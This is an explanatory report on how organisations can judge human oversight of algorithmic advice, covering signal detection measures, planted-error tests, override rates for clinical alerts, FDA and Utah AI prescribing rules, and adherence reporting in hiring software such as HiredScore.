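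The two experiments may have had opposite results partly because users intervened at different points. In the earlier one, a buyer who disagreed replaced the software's final decision, while in the later one, a merchant corrected one of the facts the software used and left the calculation to it. The products and the software's task also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to let users correct a forecast as well as reject a result.

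Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, but about 97% of the net gain came from the top-earning fifth of products, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. For some low earners, the changes reduced profit. Even a merchant with useful knowledge can make a forecast worse, according to the appendix, because each adjustment also adds some random error. The forecast improves only if the knowledge removes more error than the adjustment adds. Overall, the adjustments removed 4,130 from the variance of the forecast errors and added 2,361.

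There is much more evidence on demand forecasts because a company usually finds out how much it could have sold, whichever forecast it used. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain, where staff adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts on average. At three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 percentage points.

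Large adjustments tended to help, probably because people want a good reason before making one. Small adjustments achieved little, and *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that they often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments did much worse than downward ones, and more than a third went in the wrong direction. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points instead of 3.6.

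At the fourth company, a retailer, forecasters' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would keep the shelves from running empty, which is higher than the most likely sales. Fildes and Goodwin criticised the retailer for never defining what its forecasts meant, but accepted that their own accuracy measure had been unfair to the forecasters. Before counting an override as an error, an assessor should ask the user what they were trying to achieve.

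Forecasters' private knowledge looks less useful in newer research. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the products, and found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. An organisation therefore has to test whether its own users know something useful, and for which kinds of recommendation.

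### Separate judgment from willingness to reject

Users may accept a bad recommendation because they don't realise it is bad, or because they suspect it is but are reluctant to refuse. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must notice inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

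The method starts with two proportions. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the user rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of right recommendations that the user rejects. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the user tells wrong recommendations from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. A d′ of 0 means the user rejects wrong and right recommendations equally often, so a refusal is no evidence that a recommendation was wrong.

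Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. The hit rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. The adherence rate is 85%.

The organisation then starts asking the reviewer to explain each refusal. The reviewer now rejects only the most obvious cases, 20 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones. Adherence rises to 97%, but d′ is still about 1.53. The reviewer is just as good at telling right from wrong and has only become less willing to refuse. The table compares these results with those of two other reviewers.

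| | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | Right recommendations rejected (of 900) | Adherence rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer before the pressure | 60 | 90 | 85% | 1.53 |
| Same reviewer under pressure | 20 | 8 | 97% | 1.53 |
| Someone who rejects at random | 15 | 135 | 85% | 0 |
| Reviewer with better information | 80 | 44 | 88% | 2.5 |

The random reviewer is useless but has the same adherence rate as the original reviewer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that people complement an AI system fully only if they follow its recommendations when they are correct and override them otherwise. The reviewer with better information makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the original reviewer, yet adherence rises by only three points. Someone who judged by the adherence rate would prefer the pressure to the better information.

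A target can also be too high for any reviewer to meet safely. Since 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer would follow 90% of them. A reviewer with a 97% target can reject only 30, and so must accept at least 70 wrong recommendations to meet it. An assessor who finds an adherence target should compare it with the tool's accuracy.

### Decide what each mistake costs

Pressure raises the number of accepted errors from 40 to 80 and cuts needless refusals from 90 to 8. If each needless refusal does 1 unit of harm, the pressure prevents 82 units of harm but adds 40 accepted errors. It does more harm than good if each accepted error does more than 82 ÷ 40, or about 2, units of harm.

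For a retailer deciding whether to stock a slow-selling brake pad, accepting a wrong recommendation may well do less harm than that. For a nursing-home patient, it could easily do far more, because a few unnecessary days of care are much less serious than sending home someone who then falls. The same pressure, with the same effect on users, can therefore be sensible for the retailer but dangerous for the patient.

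The threshold of 2 only compares these two ways of reviewing, and a rejection rate between them might be better than either. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the original reviewer's behaviour minimises total harm when accepting a wrong recommendation is about four times as harmful as refusing a right one. The pressured reviewer's behaviour does so only when accepting a wrong one is about 0.8 times as harmful. A supplier that wants 97% adherence from this reviewer is acting as if accepting a wrong recommendation were less serious than refusing a right one, and an assessor can ask whether the supplier believes that.

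Someone also has to decide whose losses to count. If an insurer pays for the extra days and the patient suffers the fall, the insurer's accounts will include the cost of needless refusals but leave out much of the harm from accepted errors. Before seeing the results, the deploying organisation should agree on how much weight to give each kind of mistake with people who can speak for those affected. Once the results are known, it is tempting to choose weights that justify the existing target.

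The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that pressure changes only the reviewer's willingness to refuse. People who have to explain themselves might examine recommendations more carefully, which would raise d′. They might also stop looking for problems they don't expect to be allowed to act on, which would lower it. So an assessor has to measure both rates with and without the pressure.

Researchers on AI advice often call these mistakes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews ways to measure them and quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". The second half of the definition matters here because a pressured user may be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice but not feel free to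 act on that judgment.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance using two rates, how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Both rates require the user's first answer, so they suit organisations that already record initial judgments for a sample of cases. They leave out cases in which the user initially makes the same mistake as the tool. Those cases still count as misses in the hit rate, and they may be the hardest errors to catch.

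Knowing how much users could add is also useful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's decisions with the best result obtainable by combining their predictions with the AI's. If that best result is barely better than the AI alone, users can add little by reviewing each recommendation, and the organisation should either give them better information or stop presenting their review as a safeguard. If it is much better, users know things the organisation is failing to use.

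### Plant errors and count how many users catch

To calculate a hit rate, an assessor has to know which recommendations were wrong, and the simplest way is to insert some wrong ones deliberately. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of practical test with checklists. A checklist might cover whether someone has warned the reviewer about automation bias, or whether there is a stop button. An organisation could meet both requirements with a reviewer who never catches an error. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

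In a planted-error test, Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into each tester's coding session, and 13.6% of testers refused it (the hit rate). To tell whether testers failed to recognise the danger or just rarely refused anything, an assessor would also need the same testers' refusal rate for harmless commands.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes. The best source is past recommendations that later proved wrong, with identifying details changed. If the errors are absurd, such as a rent of $20,000 for a studio flat, users will catch nearly all of them and the organisation will learn little. The test should also include correct recommendations that look odd. Otherwise, a user who rejects everything surprising will get a perfect score.

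Errors should be about as rare in the test as they are in ordinary work. Someone who meets ten errors in an hour will start looking for more, whereas real errors may turn up once a week. The organisation should spread the planted errors over several months of normal work, with the usual caseload, screens and reports to managers. Users should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which recommendations are part of a test.

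No planted error should reach an affected person. Rent-setting software can withhold a test price before it is published. In a hospital, a false recommendation could lead to a real injection within minutes, so simulated patients are safer, even though staff may behave differently with them.

Small tests give rough estimates. If a user catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. Most organisations will therefore have to combine results across users, which is enough to judge the arrangement but not to rank individuals. The results are also best kept out of appraisals, because users who fear the test may reject far more recommendations than usual while they think it is running.

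To measure the effect of pressure, the organisation can switch off adherence reports and targets for a random half of its users and plant the same errors for everyone. If users without reports and targets catch more errors but also refuse more correct recommendations, and d′ is the same in both groups, the pressure is making users less willing to refuse. The organisation can then use the costs it agreed on earlier to decide which group did better.

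If d′ is low in both groups, removing the targets won't help much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists reasons why people miss signs of a problem, including badly designed screens, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. An organisation can test a remedy in the same way. For example, it can show some users the patient's full notes beside the recommendation and see whether they catch more errors without rejecting more good advice.

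Langer and colleagues warn that practical tests are expensive, need expertise and may not carry over from one workplace to another. An organisation may also have to repeat them after the tool or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing where its results are unclear. That is reasonable for a tool that orders brake pads, but a tool whose mistakes could injure someone or make them lose their home should have a practical test even if the checklist result is good.

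### Find out what happened after a refusal

Planted errors show whether users catch mistakes that someone has already thought of. To learn whether users catch other mistakes, an assessor has to look at real refusals, but often can't see what would have happened if the user had accepted the recommendation. If a case manager rejects a recommended discharge and keeps a patient in a nursing home for five extra days, the insurer can see what those days cost but not whether the patient would have fallen at home.

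The car-parts experiment solved this by ignoring some overrides at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues also used field experiments to measure how managers' overrides of pricing algorithms affected the commercial performance of Zalando, an online retailer. Ignoring a nurse's objection at random would be unacceptable, but an insurer could safely let a random sample of extensions stand, because those patients would get at least as much care as before. It could then compare how many patients inside and outside the sample returned to hospital within 30 days. A landlord could likewise let a random sample of rent refusals stand.

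If an experiment isn't possible, experts can review past cases. They should see what the user knew at the time, but not the recommendation, the user's decision or what happened afterwards. An expert who knows that the patient fell, for example, will find it hard not to think the danger was obvious. Two experts should judge each case independently. If they often disagree, the organisation can't treat either one's opinion as the right answer.

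The review must include accepted recommendations as well as refused ones. In the earlier example, 90 of the reviewer's 150 refusals (60%) were needless. Under pressure, 8 of 28 (29%) were. A supplier that examined only the refusals could report that users had become much better at choosing what to reject, even though the number of errors getting through had doubled.

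## Assess adherence tracking in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts and recommendations about a patient. A hospital that doesn't track how doctors respond to it can't tell whether a warning about a dangerous drug combination prevents injuries or goes unread. The case for tracking is stronger here than it was for landlords, because the advice often rests on better evidence than a rent forecast does, and the hospital, the doctor and the patient mostly want the same result.

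*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites research associating decision support with up to 81% fewer medication errors among hospital patients. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* (2025) tested messages about unsuitable prescriptions for blood thinners. Clinicians changed the prescription in just under a quarter of cases, and 97.8% of the changes matched best practice. Without tracking, the hospital would not know that clinicians had left the other prescriptions unchanged, and could not ask whether they had a good reason or had never read the message.

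### What a high override rate means

Clinicians at one hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts its software showed in 2023, according to Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at another hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings, and that override rates have stayed high for 20 years.

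When clinicians override an alert, the alert is often at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic over six months. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The worst reminded clinicians to verify which medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and clinicians took no action 99% of the time. It tended to appear when a physician opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Several other frequently overridden alerts existed mainly to satisfy regulators. Clinicians also overrode about 75% of the remaining alerts, so fixing the worst eleven would not have solved the whole problem.

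A doctor who overrides an alert may also be postponing the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor said they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A dashboard that counts these overrides as refusals penalises doctors for checking before they prescribe.

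Differences between departments can be just as misleading. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings that a patient's genes might slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 4% of these warnings in emergency care but 57% in rheumatology. They also overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had been prescribed such a painkiller before, and about 4% for everyone else. Rheumatologists treat many people with chronic pain, so they probably saw more patients who had already taken the drugs without trouble. A doctor could defend overriding a warning for that reason, although past tolerance doesn't prove that a drug is safe.

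Hospitals can also change the adherence rate through the software's settings. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where 97% of mandatory alerts stopped the prescription, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The overall rate was 33%. If the hospital had switched off its reminders, the rate would have risen to 56%, though doctors would have written almost the same prescriptions.

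A high override rate can still be a problem, because frequent false alarms make overriding a habit, and clinicians then miss the warnings that matter. The usual remedy is to remove or fix bad alerts, and to do that a hospital needs the override rate for each alert. It needs a much better justification for ranking doctors by how often they override alerts.

### Two federal rules on tracking

The US government once planned to rank doctors. A 2014 law required clinicians to consult approved software before ordering CT, MRI and other advanced scans for Medicare patients. The software compared each order with "appropriate use criteria". *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations* (American College of Cardiology, 2023) describes these criteria as evidence-based guidelines for choosing the scan most likely to help.

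Doctors had to consult the software but could order the scan against its advice. The bill to Medicare had to state whether the order followed the criteria, and the software had to give each doctor a report on their own orders at least once a year. The law then required Medicare to identify up to 5% of ordering doctors as outliers, based on low adherence, and make them get approval before ordering further scans. A doctor who made sensible decisions for unusual patients could have ended up in that group.

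The programme never reached that stage. The radiology provider had to report the ordering doctor's consultation of the software on its own claim, and could lose payment if the information was missing. AHRA's *CMS Proposal Rescinds Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC) Regulations* identifies this real-time reporting as the obstacle. Medicare's administrators had estimated that the programme would save $700 million a year in unnecessary scans, but they paused it and withdrew its regulations from 1 January 2024. It was still on hold in August 2026, according to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*. The programme therefore failed because of its billing requirements, before anyone could learn whether pressure on outliers would have helped or harmed patients. American College of Radiology (2024) reported that the administrators still urged hospitals with the software to keep using it.

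According to ASTP/ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the federal certification requirement for recording what users do with software's advice applies to "evidence-based" support, a separate category from the "predictive" support that includes AI. A product could meet the requirement by collecting feedback on a simple allergy rule but not on an AI model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The requirement also doesn't require anyone to read the feedback.

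The future of the feedback function is uncertain. The government's HTI-5 proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria and scaled back the one on decision support, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The final rule removes far fewer, so a hospital should check whether the rule still includes the feedback function before assuming the next software update will have it.

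### Does following the advice help the patient?

Suppliers' best argument for encouraging adherence is evidence that patients do better when clinicians respond to alerts. TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University and marketed by Bayesian Health, monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Adams, Henry and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics (*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, 2022). After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

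Early treatment matters in sepsis, so some of that difference may well be real. But nobody randomly assigned patients to prompt or slow confirmation, and the circumstances that delay a confirmation can also harm the patient. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect on survival. On quiet shifts, staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly and 12% of sepsis patients die. On busy shifts, they confirm 40% promptly and 18% die. With 1,000 patients on each kind of shift, 14.0% of patients with prompt confirmations die, compared with 16.5% of the rest. Prompt confirmation would therefore appear to cut deaths by 2.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patient's condition would not remove this difference, because it comes from the staff's workload.

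The comparison also leaves out patients who turned out not to have sepsis. In a companion study of the same hospitals, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) reported that clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. A target for confirming alerts would also apply to the other 62%, and some of those patients could get antibiotics they didn't need. To find out whether pressure helps, a hospital group could give every ward the same alert, add reminders and feedback in a random half, and count deaths and unnecessary treatment among all the patients flagged.

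Practice Fusion, a supplier of health-record software, shows what can happen when someone other than the patient benefits from the advice. In January 2020, the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted that it had sought nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing staff helped design the alert. Doctors who received the alerts prescribed those drugs at a higher rate than doctors who did not. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to charges that covered the payments.

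An adherence dashboard would have recorded the pain alert as a success. Doctors were unlikely to notice the problem, because an alert about pain looks like any other clinical guidance. The assessor therefore has to ask who wrote each recommendation, who paid for it, and which product sells more when doctors follow it.

Companies can also pressure clinicians directly. The telehealth company Cerebral measured how often its clinicians prescribed controlled drugs to certain patients with ADHD and planned to raise the rate to 100% or "near 100%", according to the Justice Department's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*. It audited prescribing and considered disciplining clinicians with "flags" and "strikes". No software was advising the clinicians, but a target near 100% leaves just as little room for clinical judgment when an algorithm makes the recommendation.

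### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Recent experiments have tested the effect of bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly, and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

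In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. Advice from a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, which should have helped them spot the bias. The biased advice still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference between 9.1 and 11.3 could have been due to chance.

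Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI, six cases to work through with advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half.

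These experiments used test cases, which put no patients at risk, so doctors might check advice more carefully at work. But they might check it less carefully at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Wrong advice was also far more common than it should be in a well-tested product, which gave participants more chances to become suspicious. Participants also had no adherence target to meet. A hospital that sets one encourages doctors to accept advice when they may already accept too much wrong advice.

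### Hartford's discharge dates

At Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, the care team discusses each patient on daily rounds, and the doctor sets an expected discharge date. The team then compares that date with an AI's prediction of when the patient will be ready to leave, and discusses any gap. The doctor doesn't have to adopt the prediction. Siwicki (2026) reports in *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* that the average stay fell by about 5%.

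The group has good reason to do this, since less experienced doctors may keep patients longer out of caution, and each extra day exposes patients to infections, falls and loss of strength. A gap may also mean that a patient is medically ready to leave but still waiting for a scan or a ride home, which the team can fix without changing anyone's clinical judgment. Hartford's doctors set the discharge date themselves, and the published account mentions no individual scores, whereas supervisors at naviHealth compared the stays of case managers' patients with the predicted total.

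The 5% is weak evidence for the AI, though, because Hartford compared stays before and after the change, and over the same period it standardised its rounds and assigned doctors to particular wards where it could. The group's medical executive credits the combination of the tool and these changes. Hartford also created the company behind the tool with the MIT mathematician Dimitris Bertsimas, so it has an interest in the tool's success beyond its own wards.

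If Hartford's doctors set their discharge dates before seeing the AI's prediction, the hospital can use the dates it already collects to calculate the weight of advice. Otherwise, a small gap between the doctor's date and the AI's is little evidence of the AI's influence. An assessor should also check what happens when the doctor's date is earlier than the AI's. Hartford presents the discussions as a way to reduce unnecessarily long stays. If teams question only the doctors' dates that are later than the AI's, they will shorten stays even when the AI's predictions are no better than the doctors'. Readmissions and deaths within 30 days would help show whether patients were leaving too soon.

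### Utah's shrinking physician review

In Utah, the company Nolla Health is reducing human review in stages. Its AI examines photographs and health information from adults with mild to moderate acne, then selects a topical treatment from preapproved options. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, physicians review prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and in the last stage they review only a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, while Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, says it ends at the 500th patient.

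Acne is a reasonable place to start because the treatments are fairly safe, clinicians handle severe cases and oral drugs, and many people struggle to see a dermatologist. Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations.

But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 200, there would be about a 61% chance that the first 100 cases contained none. After another 500 cases, the chance of having seen none would fall to about 5%. The middle stage is therefore much better at revealing problems, but during that stage a patient may have the prescription before a physician sees it. If clinicians disagreed with 4% of recommendations, about 20 of those 500 patients would get a treatment that a clinician would have questioned.

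The agreement rate doesn't show how carefully the physicians looked, so Nolla could test its reviewers with planted errors before each reduction in review. The assessor should also ask what result would postpone the next stage. If the next stage depends only on the number of patients, review is being reduced on a schedule rather than in response to what physicians found.

Another Utah pilot shows why agreement rates should be broken down. Doctronic's AI recommends renewals of existing prescriptions, and physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations in the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first. Physicians also judged that 31% of the cases the AI passed to a human did not need human review. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments, but Fierce Healthcare's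 *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has started an independent review.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that designs of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is accurate, but continuous review isn't always better, since a physician who has approved 400 acne cream prescriptions in a row may no longer be reading them. Careful checks of a random sample could catch more mistakes, provided the sample is large enough and someone can contact the other patients when a check reveals a pattern. Nolla's monthly reports to the state should therefore include how many prescriptions physicians sampled, how many they would have changed, and what happened to those patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla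 from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, which gives the company a reason to care about mistakes.

### What the FDA means by independent review

Utah can waive its own rules for Nolla but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in the ASCO AI in Oncology article whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so that software doesn't need FDA review. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exclusion covers only software that advises healthcare professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient. Software for patients doesn't fit that description, and the FDA's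 *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to patient software that counts as a device.

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. According to Hooper Lundy, it now says it will not enforce its requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if the software meets the other criteria. This is convenient where only one treatment makes sense, but a doctor who sees a single option has nothing on the screen to compare it with. A supplier can also easily count how often doctors accept it.

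The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. A doctor who must act within minutes, perhaps after a sepsis alert, may have no time to examine the reasoning, however clearly the software displays it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

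Exempt status shows at most that the supplier designed the software so that a doctor could review its reasoning. Whether doctors at a particular hospital do so depends on their workload and on what happens when they disagree with the software. Jabbour and colleagues found that doctors could look at an explanation and still follow biased advice. If a supplier tells the FDA that it doesn't intend doctors to rely primarily on its software, but its account staff urge hospitals towards 95% adherence, it should also have to explain how the two are consistent.

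### Checking one hospital dashboard

Suppose a hospital's chief of medicine receives a monthly dashboard that ranks doctors by the share of alerts they accept, with a target of 50%. Doctor A, who works nights and admits most of the new patients, is shown in red at 16%. Doctor B, who works days on a ward, is shown in green at 52%. The assessor asks for the underlying entries and separates out the reminders to verify a patient's earlier medicines. At this hospital, as at Mayo, these reminders usually appear too early to be useful.

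| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Verification reminders accepted | 3 of 320 | 0 of 20 |
| Other alerts accepted | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Acceptance rate on the dashboard | 16% | 52% |
| Acceptance rate without the reminders | 75% | 65% |

Doctor A accepts more of the useful alerts than Doctor B, and ranks lower only because admitting patients sets off the reminder. The hospital should fix the reminder before speaking to either doctor. The assessor then reads the reasons for A's other 20 overrides and finds that in 12, A wanted to repeat a measurement. If A did repeat it, those overrides should be counted separately from refusals.

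The assessor next watches both doctors work. They can accept an alert with one click because the software has already filled in the order, but to override it they must enter a reason and a comment. The chief of medicine emails doctors marked red and never asks those marked green about anything they accepted. Doctor B mentions accepting doubtful alerts near the end of the month and cancelling the orders afterwards. These alerts still appear in the log as acceptances, so the assessor compares the log with the orders that nurses and pharmacists carried out.

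B's 65% could still reflect good or bad judgment. To find out, the hospital runs a planted-error test on both doctors with simulated patients, and has two specialists review a sample of real acceptances and overrides. For low-risk alerts, it also hides the advice in a random sample of cases. The supplier has to disclose who wrote each alert and whether a drug company paid for it.

Finally, the assessor asks who investigates when a number changes. At Mayo, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in the software. Al Wahsh and colleagues note that the executives' dashboards could not show why such changes happened. Interviews with staff linked the rise to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19. A hospital that had only the ranking might have warned the clinicians who overrode the alert.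 It would do better to list results by alert, name a person responsible for each, and keep individual doctors' figures out of appraisals unless a review of their patients' records finds a problem.

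## Assess adherence tracking in hiring tools

Much hiring software only scores and ranks applications, so it gives recruiters nothing to dismiss, whereas a hospital can count the alerts its doctors dismiss. A recruiter who reads from the top of the list until there are enough people to interview has followed the software without recording a decision about anyone further down.

HiredScore, a product of the business software company Workday, grades applicants from A to D by how well their CVs match the job description. Applicants with an A meet or exceed the basic requirements and those with a D don't meet them, according to the product manual from Workday (2026). In *Spotlight*, a guide to the product's screening page, Weiniger tells recruiters to sort by grade and start with the person at the top. A rival, Eightfold, uses a scale of 0 to 5 to score how well a candidate matches a job, and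 employers can rank candidates by score. Once a recruiter filters for only As and Bs, the grade works as a cut-off, even if nobody at the company decided to have one.

Some software rejects people automatically. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that in 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case on algorithmic hiring bias, over a system that screened out all older applicants. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, says its matching tool never advances or rejects anyone by itself. But recruiters using Greenhouse or HiredScore can select many applicants and reject them together, so an applicant can still be rejected without anyone reading the application.

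### The 450 applications nobody opened

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. The recruiter sorts the applications by grade, opens the top 50, invites 10 applicants to interview and rejects the other 40. The recruiter then rejects the remaining 450 in one action.

If the assessor counts only the applications the recruiter opened, the adherence rate is 20% (10 accepted out of the tool's top 50), which makes the recruiter look sceptical of the tool. But if the tool's advice was to consider the top 50 and drop the rest, the recruiter followed it for 460 of the 500 applicants, or 92%. Most of those 460 are people the recruiter never considered.

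Now suppose 60 of the 500 could do the job well, 30 of them in the top 50 and 30 among the rest. The tool has made 50 mistakes, ranking 20 unsuitable people too high and 30 suitable people too low. A recruiter who reads only the top 50, however carefully, can catch only the 20 ranked too high, so the hit rate can't exceed 40%.

The ranking is still useful. A recruiter who opened 50 applications at random would find about six suitable people instead of 30. With one vacancy to fill, the employer loses little by missing the other 30 suitable applicants. The loss falls mainly on those applicants, who can't complain because they don't know that nobody read their applications.

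Suppliers' evidence that the grades work can have the same gap. In *HiredScore Grades*, Weiniger cites a "clear correlation" between top grades and reaching an interview. Recruiters who follow the guide read the As and Bs first, so some correlation would appear even if the grades were random. In the example, 20% of the top 50 got an interview and none of the others did. To test the grades, the employer would need to know how low-graded applicants do when someone reads their applications without seeing the grade.

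Rejecting applications unread can also train the software. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) explains that its grading tool learns from an employer's past choices, using candidates who moved forward as good examples and those declined before an interview as bad ones, typically once there are 20 of each. If a recruiter rejects 450 people because of their grades, training on those rejections may reinforce the tool's grading.

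### What suppliers report about recruiters

HiredScore gives employers a figure called "adoption". To calculate it, Workday divides the number of days a recruiter did anything in HiredScore by the number of days they could have used it, meaning days when they changed any applicant's status. In the manual's example, a recruiter updates ten applications in the company's main recruiting system on Monday and one in HiredScore on Tuesday, so adoption for the week is one day out of two, or 50%.

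Adoption measures how much recruiters use the tool, and it is very weak evidence of whether they agree with its grades. A recruiter who logs in to HiredScore every day, reads every application and ignores the grades has 100% adoption. A recruiter who handles interviews in the main system on four days, then logs in to HiredScore on the fifth and rejects every C and D at once, has 20% adoption despite following the grades almost completely.

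Employers can also see who isn't using the software. Workday's *How to Use HiredScore Adoption Reporting* describes totals for users who were active in a chosen period, who didn't log in during it and who have never logged in. Recruiters have their own "My Stats" page, which shows the share of the software's suggested candidates they haven't viewed. These candidates are people the software finds in the employer's records, such as past applicants. Viewing a candidate takes little effort, and a recruiter can then reject that candidate without worsening the figure.

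The same page also shows the percentage of candidates who have been waiting as "new" for seven days. This figure could do more to increase adherence, although it isn't about the tool's advice. Lowering it helps applicants who would otherwise hear nothing for a month. But a recruiter with 450 unread applications can lower it in about a minute by ticking 450 boxes instead of reading them.

Disagreeing with the software takes longer than agreeing, because recruiters can change a grade and give a reason only from each applicant's profile, one at a time, whereas they can change statuses in bulk. The adoption report's definitions don't include a count of changed grades, so an employer would have to look elsewhere to find out how often its recruiters thought the software was wrong.

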